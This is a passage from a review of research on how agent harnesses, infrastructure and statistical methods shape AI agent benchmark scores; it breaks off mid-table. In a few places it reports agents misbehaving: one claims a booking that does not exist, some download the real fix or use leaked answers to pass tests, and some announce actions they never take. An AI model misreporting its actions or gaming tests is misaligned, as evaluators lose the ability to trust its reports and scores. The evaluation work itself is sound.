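The average for Opus combines two opposite results. In the native harness, Opus scored 9.0 points lower on the company's code (−17.2 to −0.8) and 23.7 points higher on the contest problems (+2.6 to +44.7). GPT-5.5 didn't show this pattern because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. Randomly shuffling the task labels produces a contrast as large as the one for Opus only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and nobody knows how many other splits would have seemed equally natural. There were also only 19 contest problems, so the pattern is worth testing on new tasks but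 isn't yet a reason to choose a harness.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) compared native and shared harnesses with five newer models. Each agent had to improve the code of another agent's harness, and its score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved on hidden tasks. On OfficeQA, for example, Claude Opus 5 working in OpenCode closed 63% of the gap between the original harness's score and a perfect score.

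Across five models and four benchmarks, models scored higher in the shared harness, OpenCode, in 11 comparisons and higher in their native harnesses in 9. Opus 5 did better in OpenCode on all four benchmarks, while Kimi K3 did better in its native Kimi CLI on all four. Some of these gaps are tiny. Ursekar and colleagues report that 11 of the 20 exceed their allowance for noise, but they based that allowance on the median difference between two scorings of the same improved harness, which chance alone can easily exceed. The allowance also leaves out variation between repeated attempts at the job, and Kimi K3's two attempts at OfficeQA in OpenCode scored 0.23 and 0.59.

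Liu and Han provide the best evidence for a recent leading model. On 391 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The 90% intervals for Claude Code's lead range from about 0 to 4 points. A larger advantage would be hard to see on this benchmark because the model solves nearly every task in all three harnesses.

None of these gaps is close to the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. Much of the difference is probably due to the alternative harness, since OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and deepagents are general-purpose and lack CORE-Agent's detailed instructions.

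### Trimming the history

A harness change can have a large effect if it removes an obstacle that was ending runs early. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of a harness called Yuj. The plain version sends the model the whole conversation at every step and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. Once the conversation fills half the window, the modified version cuts all but the four newest tool results down to their beginning and end. It also tells the model to try something else if the model repeats a failing command or keeps rereading files without editing, and it guards against a few predictable command errors.

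The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved.

| Context window | Plain | Modified | Solved only in modified | Solved only in plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

In the smallest window, the split of 34 to 5 is far too uneven to be due to chance, although Lewis ran each task only once per version. Three other open models also improved in that window, with Devstral rising from 22 tasks to 53. In the largest window, the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +4.7, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The contrast was similar on SWE-bench Pro, with 31 tasks against 72 in a tight window and 101 against 99 in a wide one. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, the modified version solved no more tasks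 than the original in the wide window, but the average share of required tests passed rose from 24% to 31%.

Much of the benefit may come from letting the model continue. In the smallest window, the model took 6,517 turns with the modified harness and 3,280 with the plain one, which often stopped because the window was full. Lewis tested all the modifications together, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from trimming and how much from the responses to stalled work.

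A wider window helped even more than the modifications, raising the plain version from 43 tasks to 102, though Lewis tested the window sizes at different times. The leading commercial models have windows far larger than 20,000 tokens, so the tight-window result is probably relevant to them mainly on tasks long enough to fill those windows.

### Similar pass rates at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. They divided each agent's total use of tokens, or word fragments, by the number of tasks it solved.

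| | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen, tokens per solved task | 28,000 | 1,148,000 | 841,000 |
| MiniMax, tokens per solved task | 37,000 | 1,547,000 | 843,000 |

Each model's pass rates differ by at most 8 points across harnesses, and the interval for that largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. With 50 tasks and outcomes that differ on 20% of them, a comparison reliably detects only differences of about 16 points or more, so these results can't show that the harnesses are equally good.

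The study's 40-fold difference in tokens is probably much too large. Goose's total for Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, but an agent normally resends its instructions, tool definitions and history with every call. Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens for the instructions and tool definitions alone in mini-SWE-agent, one of the plainest harnesses available. Goose's count therefore seems to leave out most of the text Goose resends. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting may contribute to the ratio, but maintain that it is robust because it uses Goose's reported totals.

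The first version of Arjmandi's paper overstated the cost of deepagents because his software counted cached tokens twice for deepagents and once for the native harnesses. Cached tokens repeat text that the provider has recently processed, and providers charge less for them. The first version put deepagents' cost per solved task at 2.6 times the native cost for Opus and 1.8 times for GPT-5.5. The corrected estimates are 1.3 to 1.6 times for Opus and 1.2 times for GPT-5.5. Whether deepagents costs more at all is uncertain for Opus, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no record of their usage.

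Liu and Han priced each run from its recorded tokens and found that the cost difference between harnesses depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. A light harness can also use more tokens. Although mini-SWE-agent sends the least text at the start, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, with the growing history sent again at each step.

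### What logs add

An agent's log often gives a good indication of why it failed, which a pass rate doesn't show. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt, including the outputs, tool calls and reasoning. It distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

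Vats and Golev sorted failures into six categories and found patterns that appeared with the same harness under both models. The clearest was in OpenHands-SDK, where 14 of 100 attempts ended with the agent accepting a plausible but wrong solution. The other two harnesses had no failures of this type. The evidence for a distinctive Goose pattern is weaker. Vats and Golev say Goose tends to stop cleanly when it is stuck, but that category makes up 58% of the failures in both Goose and OpenCode. Settings also explain some of the differences between harnesses. OpenCode never ran out of turns because it had no turn limit, whereas the other two stopped at 40.

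Logs also show how a time limit affects scores. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed by then. Across all models, 81 runs reached the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch. With Opus 4.8, the shared harness reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those patches passed. The native harness reached it once, and that patch failed.

Under an early design document for the study, all these timed-out runs would have counted as failures. That rule lowers the shared harness's score from 50.0% to 43.1%, and the native harness goes from trailing by 1 point to leading by almost 6. Grading the patch measures whether the agent found a fix. Counting timeouts as failures also takes into account whether it finished in time, which may matter more to someone waiting for the agent.

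If evaluators save intermediate versions of the code, they can tell when an agent first had a correct solution. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) ran every intermediate solution against the tests. Smaller models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, typically wrote hundreds or thousands more tokens after their first correct solution. A harness that detected this point and stopped the agent there could save time and money without changing the pass rate.

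A failure found in the logs may explain a score gap between harnesses, but confirming this requires fixing the failure and rerunning the tasks. On 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found 34 attempts that OpenCode had ended because a response reached the length limit, and all but one had failed. The same problem occurred in 52 Claude Code attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

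They then reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the limit, twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. The higher limit raised passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). That is six or seven more tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set. The cut-off responses may therefore explain only part of OpenCode's 8-point deficit.

The way a run stopped may not be the reason it failed. On the 45 hard tasks, 11 mini-SWE-agent attempts ended because the history overflowed the context window. Most were on tasks that the same model also failed in Claude Code and OpenCode, which compress the history. Someone who read only the mini-SWE-agent logs would probably overestimate the benefit of better memory management.

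Logs can also omit the detail needed to explain a result. Arjmandi reduced the limit on tool output in deepagents from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks and saw no clear change in cost. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so readers can't tell whether any output reached either limit.

Reading logs can reveal that a comparison is invalid, as it did when HAL's team found leaked test answers. Liu and Han initially gave their agents web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, the agent downloaded the project's real fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

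Developers use logs to find mismatches between a model's intended action and what the harness did. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article by the makers of the Simple Strands Agent harness, describes a model trying to change one instance of a line of code that appears in several places. A poorly designed harness changes every instance, while a better one rejects the edit and requests more surrounding text.

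Some fixes work only for certain models. Instructions such as "make 50+ tool calls" stopped Claude models from reasoning too long before checking anything, but Gemini and Grok models often took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it.

### Providers, interfaces and computing resources

Two runs of the same agent can differ because of software or hardware outside the harness. Several companies may host the same open model, each with its own software and limits. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, on open models through different providers and averaged four runs. The provider affected every model's score. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, and others cut responses off below their advertised limits. One provider didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

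Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several retries. It doesn't do this for the scores it publishes, so those scores should vary less. But these questions take one call each, while an agent may make dozens of calls per task and so has more chances to meet an error. Provider differences may also have affected the comparison by Vats and Golev. They reached both models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, and did not fix which provider handled them.

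The interface to the model can matter even more. MiniMax (2025) explains the 23-point effect that Epoch AI cites. The company's M2 model reasons between tool calls, but the most widely used interface has no way to send that reasoning back with the next request. M2 scored 87 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with its earlier reasoning sent back and 64 without it. Sending the reasoning back raised scores by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, 7.8 on GAIA and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

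MiniMax cites these figures to recommend its own interface, so an independent test would be useful. The mechanism is plausible, though, since a model that loses its plan at every step has to reconstruct it. The example also shows that interface and harness can be hard to separate, because the interface prevents the harness from putting the earlier reasoning in the context.

Computing resources affect scores as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. With no limits, the score was 6 points higher than at the strictest level, and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

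Fewer crashes explain at most part of this gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most errors but did not clearly change the score, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which exceeds a low memory limit before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A memory limit can therefore change which model does better, just as a harness can.

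The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the resources are documented and matched.

The Simple Strands Agent team also found that removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 typically raised accuracy by 5–10%. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* adds two causes that a tester could easily miss. A slow connection to the model uses up the agent's time, and tasks running on the same machine share its network bandwidth, so each takes longer to download the software it needs.

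Unequal resources can affect paired studies too. Arjmandi ran GPT-5.5 with 4 GB of memory in its native harness and 8 GB in the shared one. If memory mattered on those tasks, the study understated the native harness's performance.

Benchmark maintainers have started to fix these problems. An update from Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, and the largest gains came where outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty task descriptions had caused the failures. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. A slow harness should now lose few points to timeouts, although its users will still wait longer.

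## Experiments that cross models with harnesses

Running one model in two harnesses shows how changing the harness affects that model. To find out whether other models would gain as much, a tester has to run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Several groups published such crossed experiments in 2026, and their estimates of how much the harness matters relative to the model differ more than a hundredfold.

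### Splitting a grid of scores

*MedicalHarness* uses the standard way of dividing up the scores from a crossed experiment. If model $m$ runs in harness $h$, its score on run $r$ is

$$B_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average across harnesses lies from $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is how far the harness's average across models lies from $\mu$. If each harness helped every model equally, $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$ would predict the average score for each model-harness pair. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the amount by which the pair's actual average differs from that sum, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is run-to-run noise.

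If every model-harness pair has the same number of runs, the variances of the four parts add up to the total variance. With only one run per pair, nobody can tell the interaction from the noise.

Zhang and colleagues summarise a grid with two other numbers. Harness variance, $\overline{HV}$, is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over models. Model variance, $\overline{MV}$, is the variance of the models' scores within one harness, averaged over harnesses. A proof in *MedicalHarness* shows how they relate to the decomposition:

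$$\overline{HV} = V_H + V_I \qquad \overline{MV} = V_M + V_I$$

$V_H$ and $V_M$ are the variances of the harness and model effects. $V_I$ is the variance of the interaction, including any noise left in the pair averages. Because $V_I$ enters both numbers, a large interaction or a lot of noise moves their ratio closer to 1.

### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, when models have similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. They call this the binding constraint thesis. To test it, they crossed three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair and a limit of 50 steps.

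The three harnesses build on one another. The minimal one keeps the whole history in the context, doesn't retry failed tool calls and accepts an empty patch. The improved one summarises old steps, offers fewer tools and retries failures. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
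| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Every model improves at every step, for a total gain of 8.5 to 13 points. Harness variance is 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the model variance of 2.4.

GPT-5.4 averages 59.0 across harnesses, and the minimal harness averages 4.9 below the overall average. If the two effects simply added, that pair would score 54.1. It scores 55.0, and the 0.9 difference is interaction and noise. Repeating this for every pair gives $V_H \approx 16.7$, $V_M \approx 0.6$ and $V_I \approx 1.8$. About three-quarters of the reported model variance is therefore interaction and noise. Dividing $V_H$ by $V_M$ alone, rather than by the reported model variance, would give a ratio of about 30.

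Neither ratio means much, because the grid doesn't show a clear average difference between the models. An analysis of variance converts each part of the variation into a mean square, which adjusts for the number of scores behind it. If the models didn't differ on average, the mean square for models should be about as large as the one for the interaction. It is 2.5, compared with 4.1 for the interaction and 75 for the harnesses. The harness effect is clear, but the best estimate of the variance between these models is zero. Dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any large ratio.

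The models were bound to be hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues picked them because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 points. This fits the thesis, which covers only comparable models, but it also makes the thesis close to true by construction. If the models tie exactly on average, $V_M$ is zero and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{V_H + V_I}{V_I} = 1 + \frac{V_H}{V_I}$$

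which can't be less than 1, however little the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues say that a crossed experiment with $\overline{MV} > \overline{HV}$ on comparable models would refute them. The better the matching, the less room there is for that result. They don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they acknowledge that a leaderboard affected by harnesses is a poor way to decide which models are comparable.

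Their evidence from public leaderboards has a different weakness. They point out that six leading models span 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in a shared harness, less than the 9.5-point gap between their two scores for Claude Opus 4.5. But with Joobandi's score for Opus in Claude Code, the Opus gap is 3.9 points, which is smaller than the spread across the six models.

### Whether models really change places

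Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals between harnesses and find six in nine comparisons. With three harnesses, any two models can change order in at most two of the three harness comparisons, so six is the maximum possible.

Chance alone would also often produce this result. If the three models were equally good and luck decided their order in each harness, all six reversals would appear in 17 of 36 equally likely cases, or 47% of the time. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. In the first run alone, the models in those three comparisons were tied, so only three reversals remain.

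Whether the others exceed the noise depends on how much noise there was. Three of the nine pairs solved the same number of tasks in both runs, and the other six differed by one task. Liu and Han found that repeating a run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on most of SWE-bench Verified changed the outcome of 6 to 8% of tasks. At that rate, the chance of such close agreement in all nine pairs is below one in a thousand. The agents' results may have been unusually repeatable, or the runs may not have been fully independent.

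If the runs are taken at face value, the larger reversals are real for these 100 tasks. With ordinary noise, however, the margin on a gap between two models is about ±4 points, and only GLM-5.1's five-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the full harness exceeds it. That would not establish a reversal, because each model would need a convincing lead over the other in a different harness.

A much larger experiment has reversals that are harder to dismiss. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. They ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task, for 53,100 runs. The pairing of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Hermes is missing because the harness couldn't fix which provider served the model. Some of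 the scores are below.

| | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4% | 35.9% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

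GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in Codex and trails it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Each score averages 900 attempts, so the margin of error from variation between attempts is at most about ±4.5 points for each gap. Each model beats the other in its own company's harness, but both score highest in a harness that neither company built.

In Koc and colleagues' results, the effect of a harness varies by model, and these differences nearly cancel when averaged across models. The averages in the bottom row therefore differ by only 2.4 points, from which Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness had little effect. But for the 11 models that ran on every harness, $V_H$ is 0.8 and $V_I$ is 9.4, and variation between attempts can account for less than 2 of that 9.4. Compared with each model's own average, Muse Wonder Full scores 9 points lower with Claude Code, and Sonnet 5.5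 scores 4 points higher.

Some of the interaction between model and harness may come from the grading. A task counts as solved only if the agent meets every criterion, and many tasks require it to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the required sources. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. A tendency to answer briefly can therefore look like a difference in competence. Several of the paper's authors maintain OpenClaw, but its lead over Pi is 0.01 points, which is too small to suggest much favouritism.

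Liu and Han also found effects that depend on which model is paired with which harness. On their 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses was best for two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for best on the remaining model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on those tasks, although it had clearly trailed with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. Averaged over models, no harness was clearly ahead.

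They also checked whether a harness reliably wins on particular tasks. In 12 cases, two harnesses had different results on a task in both of two runs, and the same harness won both times in 5 of them. In the same test between two models, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. The numbers are small, but the models had lasting strengths on particular tasks, while the harnesses showed no sign of any.

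### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Harness effects might fade as models improve, since a better model needs less help. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction before collecting any data. Starace ran three Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness is a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a plan before it gets any tools. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs that ended because of a software fault.

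| | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrinks from the smallest Claude model to the largest, as predicted. On the harder ones, Opus has the largest gap of any model, scoring 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness and 56% in the simple loop. The interaction between model and harness was highly significant regardless of how Starace handled the missing runs, so the harnesses affected some models more than others.

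The 28-point gap doesn't show that dividing the work helps, because the simple loop had a web browser but lacked the search tool and text editor that the other two harnesses had. The size of the gap also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished. Most of the rest failed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which mainly ended Claude runs in the two more structured harnesses. The gap for Opus is 28 points if those runs are left out and 14 if they are counted as failures. The error followed a failed attempt to fetch a web page, so the lost runs may have been harder than average. If so, leaving them out inflates the structured harnesses' scores, and the true gap is between the two figures.

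The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence of a harness effect. The difference between a best and a worst score can't be negative, so noise alone produces a positive gap. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be mostly noise.

Results on coding tasks are similarly mixed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared the plain mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. If two runs disagree on 20% of tasks, each of those gaps has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so the decline could be due to chance. With DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the oldest model, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points for the newest.

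Their figures from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard show a steeper decline. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain also more than halves in log-odds, so the stronger model's smaller room for improvement in percentage points doesn't explain the decline.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a program from scratch. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 7.3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Hu and colleagues saw a similar turning point on GitTaskBench, which has 54 open-ended jobs that use existing code. They suggest that weak models can't make use of a complex harness, and that strong models no longer need one for routine bug fixes, which developers may also have trained them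 on.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and coding tasks, giving partial credit. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9.1 points for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 13.5 for both GLM models. A task is completed in full only if every part is right, so a harness that often causes one small omission can sharply lower that share while barely changing the average score.

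ShellBench shows no decline either. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, varies by 9.9 points across harnesses, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest, varies by 6.2. In log-odds, the two ranges are almost identical.

These results make sense if harnesses help in two ways. Repairing malformed commands or restarting a stalled run makes up for a model's weaknesses, so it matters less as models improve. Planning tools, subagents and memory help only models that can manage them, and they can become more useful as models improve, as a memory tool seemed to when Anthropic gave it to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. If so, harness effects should shrink on tasks that strong models can do with just a command line and persist on other tasks.

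### What produces the largest gaps

The largest gaps between harnesses often come from one model working badly with one harness. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the scores of nine of the ten models vary by 5.0 to 9.5 points across harnesses, while Qwen3.8-27B's varies by 39, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Qwen accounts for 83% of the harness variance in the grid. In the Goose runs they inspected, Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the same files through Goose's command line.

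The quality of the adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who used the minimal adapter would have found a large harness effect that was mostly due to the adapter.

Some large gaps remain unexplained. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran up to four models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks spanning several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Codex and in Pi, although almost every run in those two harnesses ended normally. The team suspected that the model was announcing actions without taking them. This happened in 40% of the Pi runs and 7% of the Codex runs, but those runs scored barely lower than the rest,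 so it can't be the main cause.

In other cases, the harnesses differ mainly in whether the agent delivers an answer. *MedicalHarness* ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses for the same model. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one Qwen model, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs.

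Long tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or run out of room. The clearest contrast, in *When Agents Fail*, is between LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over a very long context, and VitaBench, which tests conversations with customers.

| | LOCA-Bench, worst to best harness | VitaBench, worst to best harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 20.7% to 50.7% | 38.0% to 49.1% |
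| MiniMax M3 | 12.7% to 87.0% | 45.1% to 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 8.3% to 54.0% | 40.3% to 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.7% to 36.3% | 22.9% to 31.2% |

On LOCA-Bench, all four models did best in the Codex harness. The reason may be how Codex handles long histories, but the experiment compared whole harnesses, so it can't isolate that effect.

*MedicalHarness* did isolate one such mechanism, the summarising of old text, using a harness whose parts the team could switch off separately. With input limited to about 65,000 tokens, switching off summarising caused a Qwen model to overflow the limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. In the ordinary product harnesses, which had the models' full context windows, summarising happened in only 2 to 5% of runs, so it could explain little of the gaps between those harnesses.

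Summaries can also lower scores. When Hu and colleagues added context compression to mini-SWE-agent, ProgramBench scores fell by 4.9 points for one model and 3.9 for the other, probably because the compressed history left out details of the program that the agent needed later. Like the trimming in Lewis's experiment, compression seems to help when the agent would otherwise run out of space in its context window.

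### Why the variance ratio has no fixed value

The ratio of harness variance to model variance depends on which models, harnesses and tasks an experiment includes. The table gives this ratio for several crossed experiments. Zhang and colleagues report the first figure, and the medical figures come from *MedicalHarness*. The others are calculated from the published scores.

| Tasks | Models | Harnesses | $\overline{HV}/\overline{MV}$ |
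|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3, nearly tied | 3, minimal to full | 7.8 |
| LOCA-Bench | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| VitaBench | the same 4 | the same 4 | 0.14 |
| ShellBench | the top 3 | 5 | 2.2 |
| ShellBench | 11 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Harness-Bench | 10 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Medical tasks, four types | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| SWE-bench Verified, up to 445 tasks | 4 | 3 products | 0.06 |

The result depends most on how far apart the models' scores are. Across all the models on ShellBench, the choice of model matters about 23 times as much as the harness by this measure. In the same runs, when only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol are compared, the harness matters about twice as much as the model, because their averages are within 1.1 points of each other. The harness is therefore worth considering when choosing among these three, but it matters very little when choosing between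 Astra and GPT-6 Luna.

The ratio also depends on which harnesses are compared. Leaving out Claude Code lowers it from 2.2 to 1.0 for the top three ShellBench models. The experiment in the first row of the table included a deliberately crude minimal harness, while Liu and Han, in the last row, used three harnesses that people work with. Both experiments used SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of harnesses probably explains most of the difference between their results.

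Dropping models can move the ratio in either direction. On Harness-Bench it is 0.55 with all ten models. Dropping Qwen3.8-27B, which did very badly in Goose, lowers it to 0.32 because most of the harness variance disappears. Dropping Gemma-4-31B as well raises it to 0.96 because the remaining eight models have similar scores. Those eight are a fair test of the binding constraint thesis, and for them harness variance and model variance are nearly equal.

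The results of the medical experiment also depend on which models are included. On average across its four types of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. Changing the model mattered more than changing the harness on every type of task. But when *MedicalHarness* considered only three of the five models, the ratio of the harness effect to the model effect on questions about long patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45.

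Comparing ranges instead of variances creates another problem, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. Liu and Han cite results from *Agents' Last Exam* in which twelve models span 16.8 points in one harness, while five harnesses span 4.9 points with one model. The first range is 3.4 times the second. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, adjusting for the unequal numbers of models and harnesses reduces the ratio to about 2.5.

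The number of runs also affects the ratio, since noise adds to both variances. Noise can also make harnesses appear to differ when they don't. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, Liu and Han found all three harnesses within 0.2 points in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024 after correction). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

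Yao and colleagues had only one run per task, but they checked whether the differences between pairings carried over to new tasks. They used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then compared those choices with a single shared harness on the remaining tasks. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed mean scores by no more than 0.14. In this grid, choosing harnesses by their mean scores would have gained almost nothing over using one good harness for every model.

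## Statistical models that split a score into model and harness parts

When every model has been run in every harness, simple averages are enough to separate model effects from harness effects, as in *MedicalHarness*. Public data usually have too many gaps for that. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Only 209 of the 702 possible pairings had been run. With data like these, analysts assume a formula for how model and harness effects combine, then estimate its terms from the pairings that were run.

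### Ability plus harness minus difficulty

Item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one term for the model and one for the harness. If $P$ is the probability that model $m$ in harness $h$ solves task $i$, then

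$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \phi_h - b_i$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\phi_h$ is the harness's contribution and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. For example, a model with ability 1.5 in a harness that contributes 0.5 has log-odds of 1 on a task of difficulty 1, or a 73% chance of solving it. In a harness that contributes −0.5, its chance is 50%.

For HAL's models and harnesses, the formula describes 702 pairings with only 67 numbers, including pairings nobody ran. This relies on the assumption that a change of harness shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every model and every task. In terms of measurement invariance, harnesses may differ in intercepts but not loadings. The formula has no term for a harness that suits one model especially well or helps only with web tasks.

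### Why models must share harnesses

Suppose two labs each test two models, and each lab uses only its own harness. The table shows the log-odds of success on a task of difficulty zero.

| | Lab 1's harness | Lab 2's harness |
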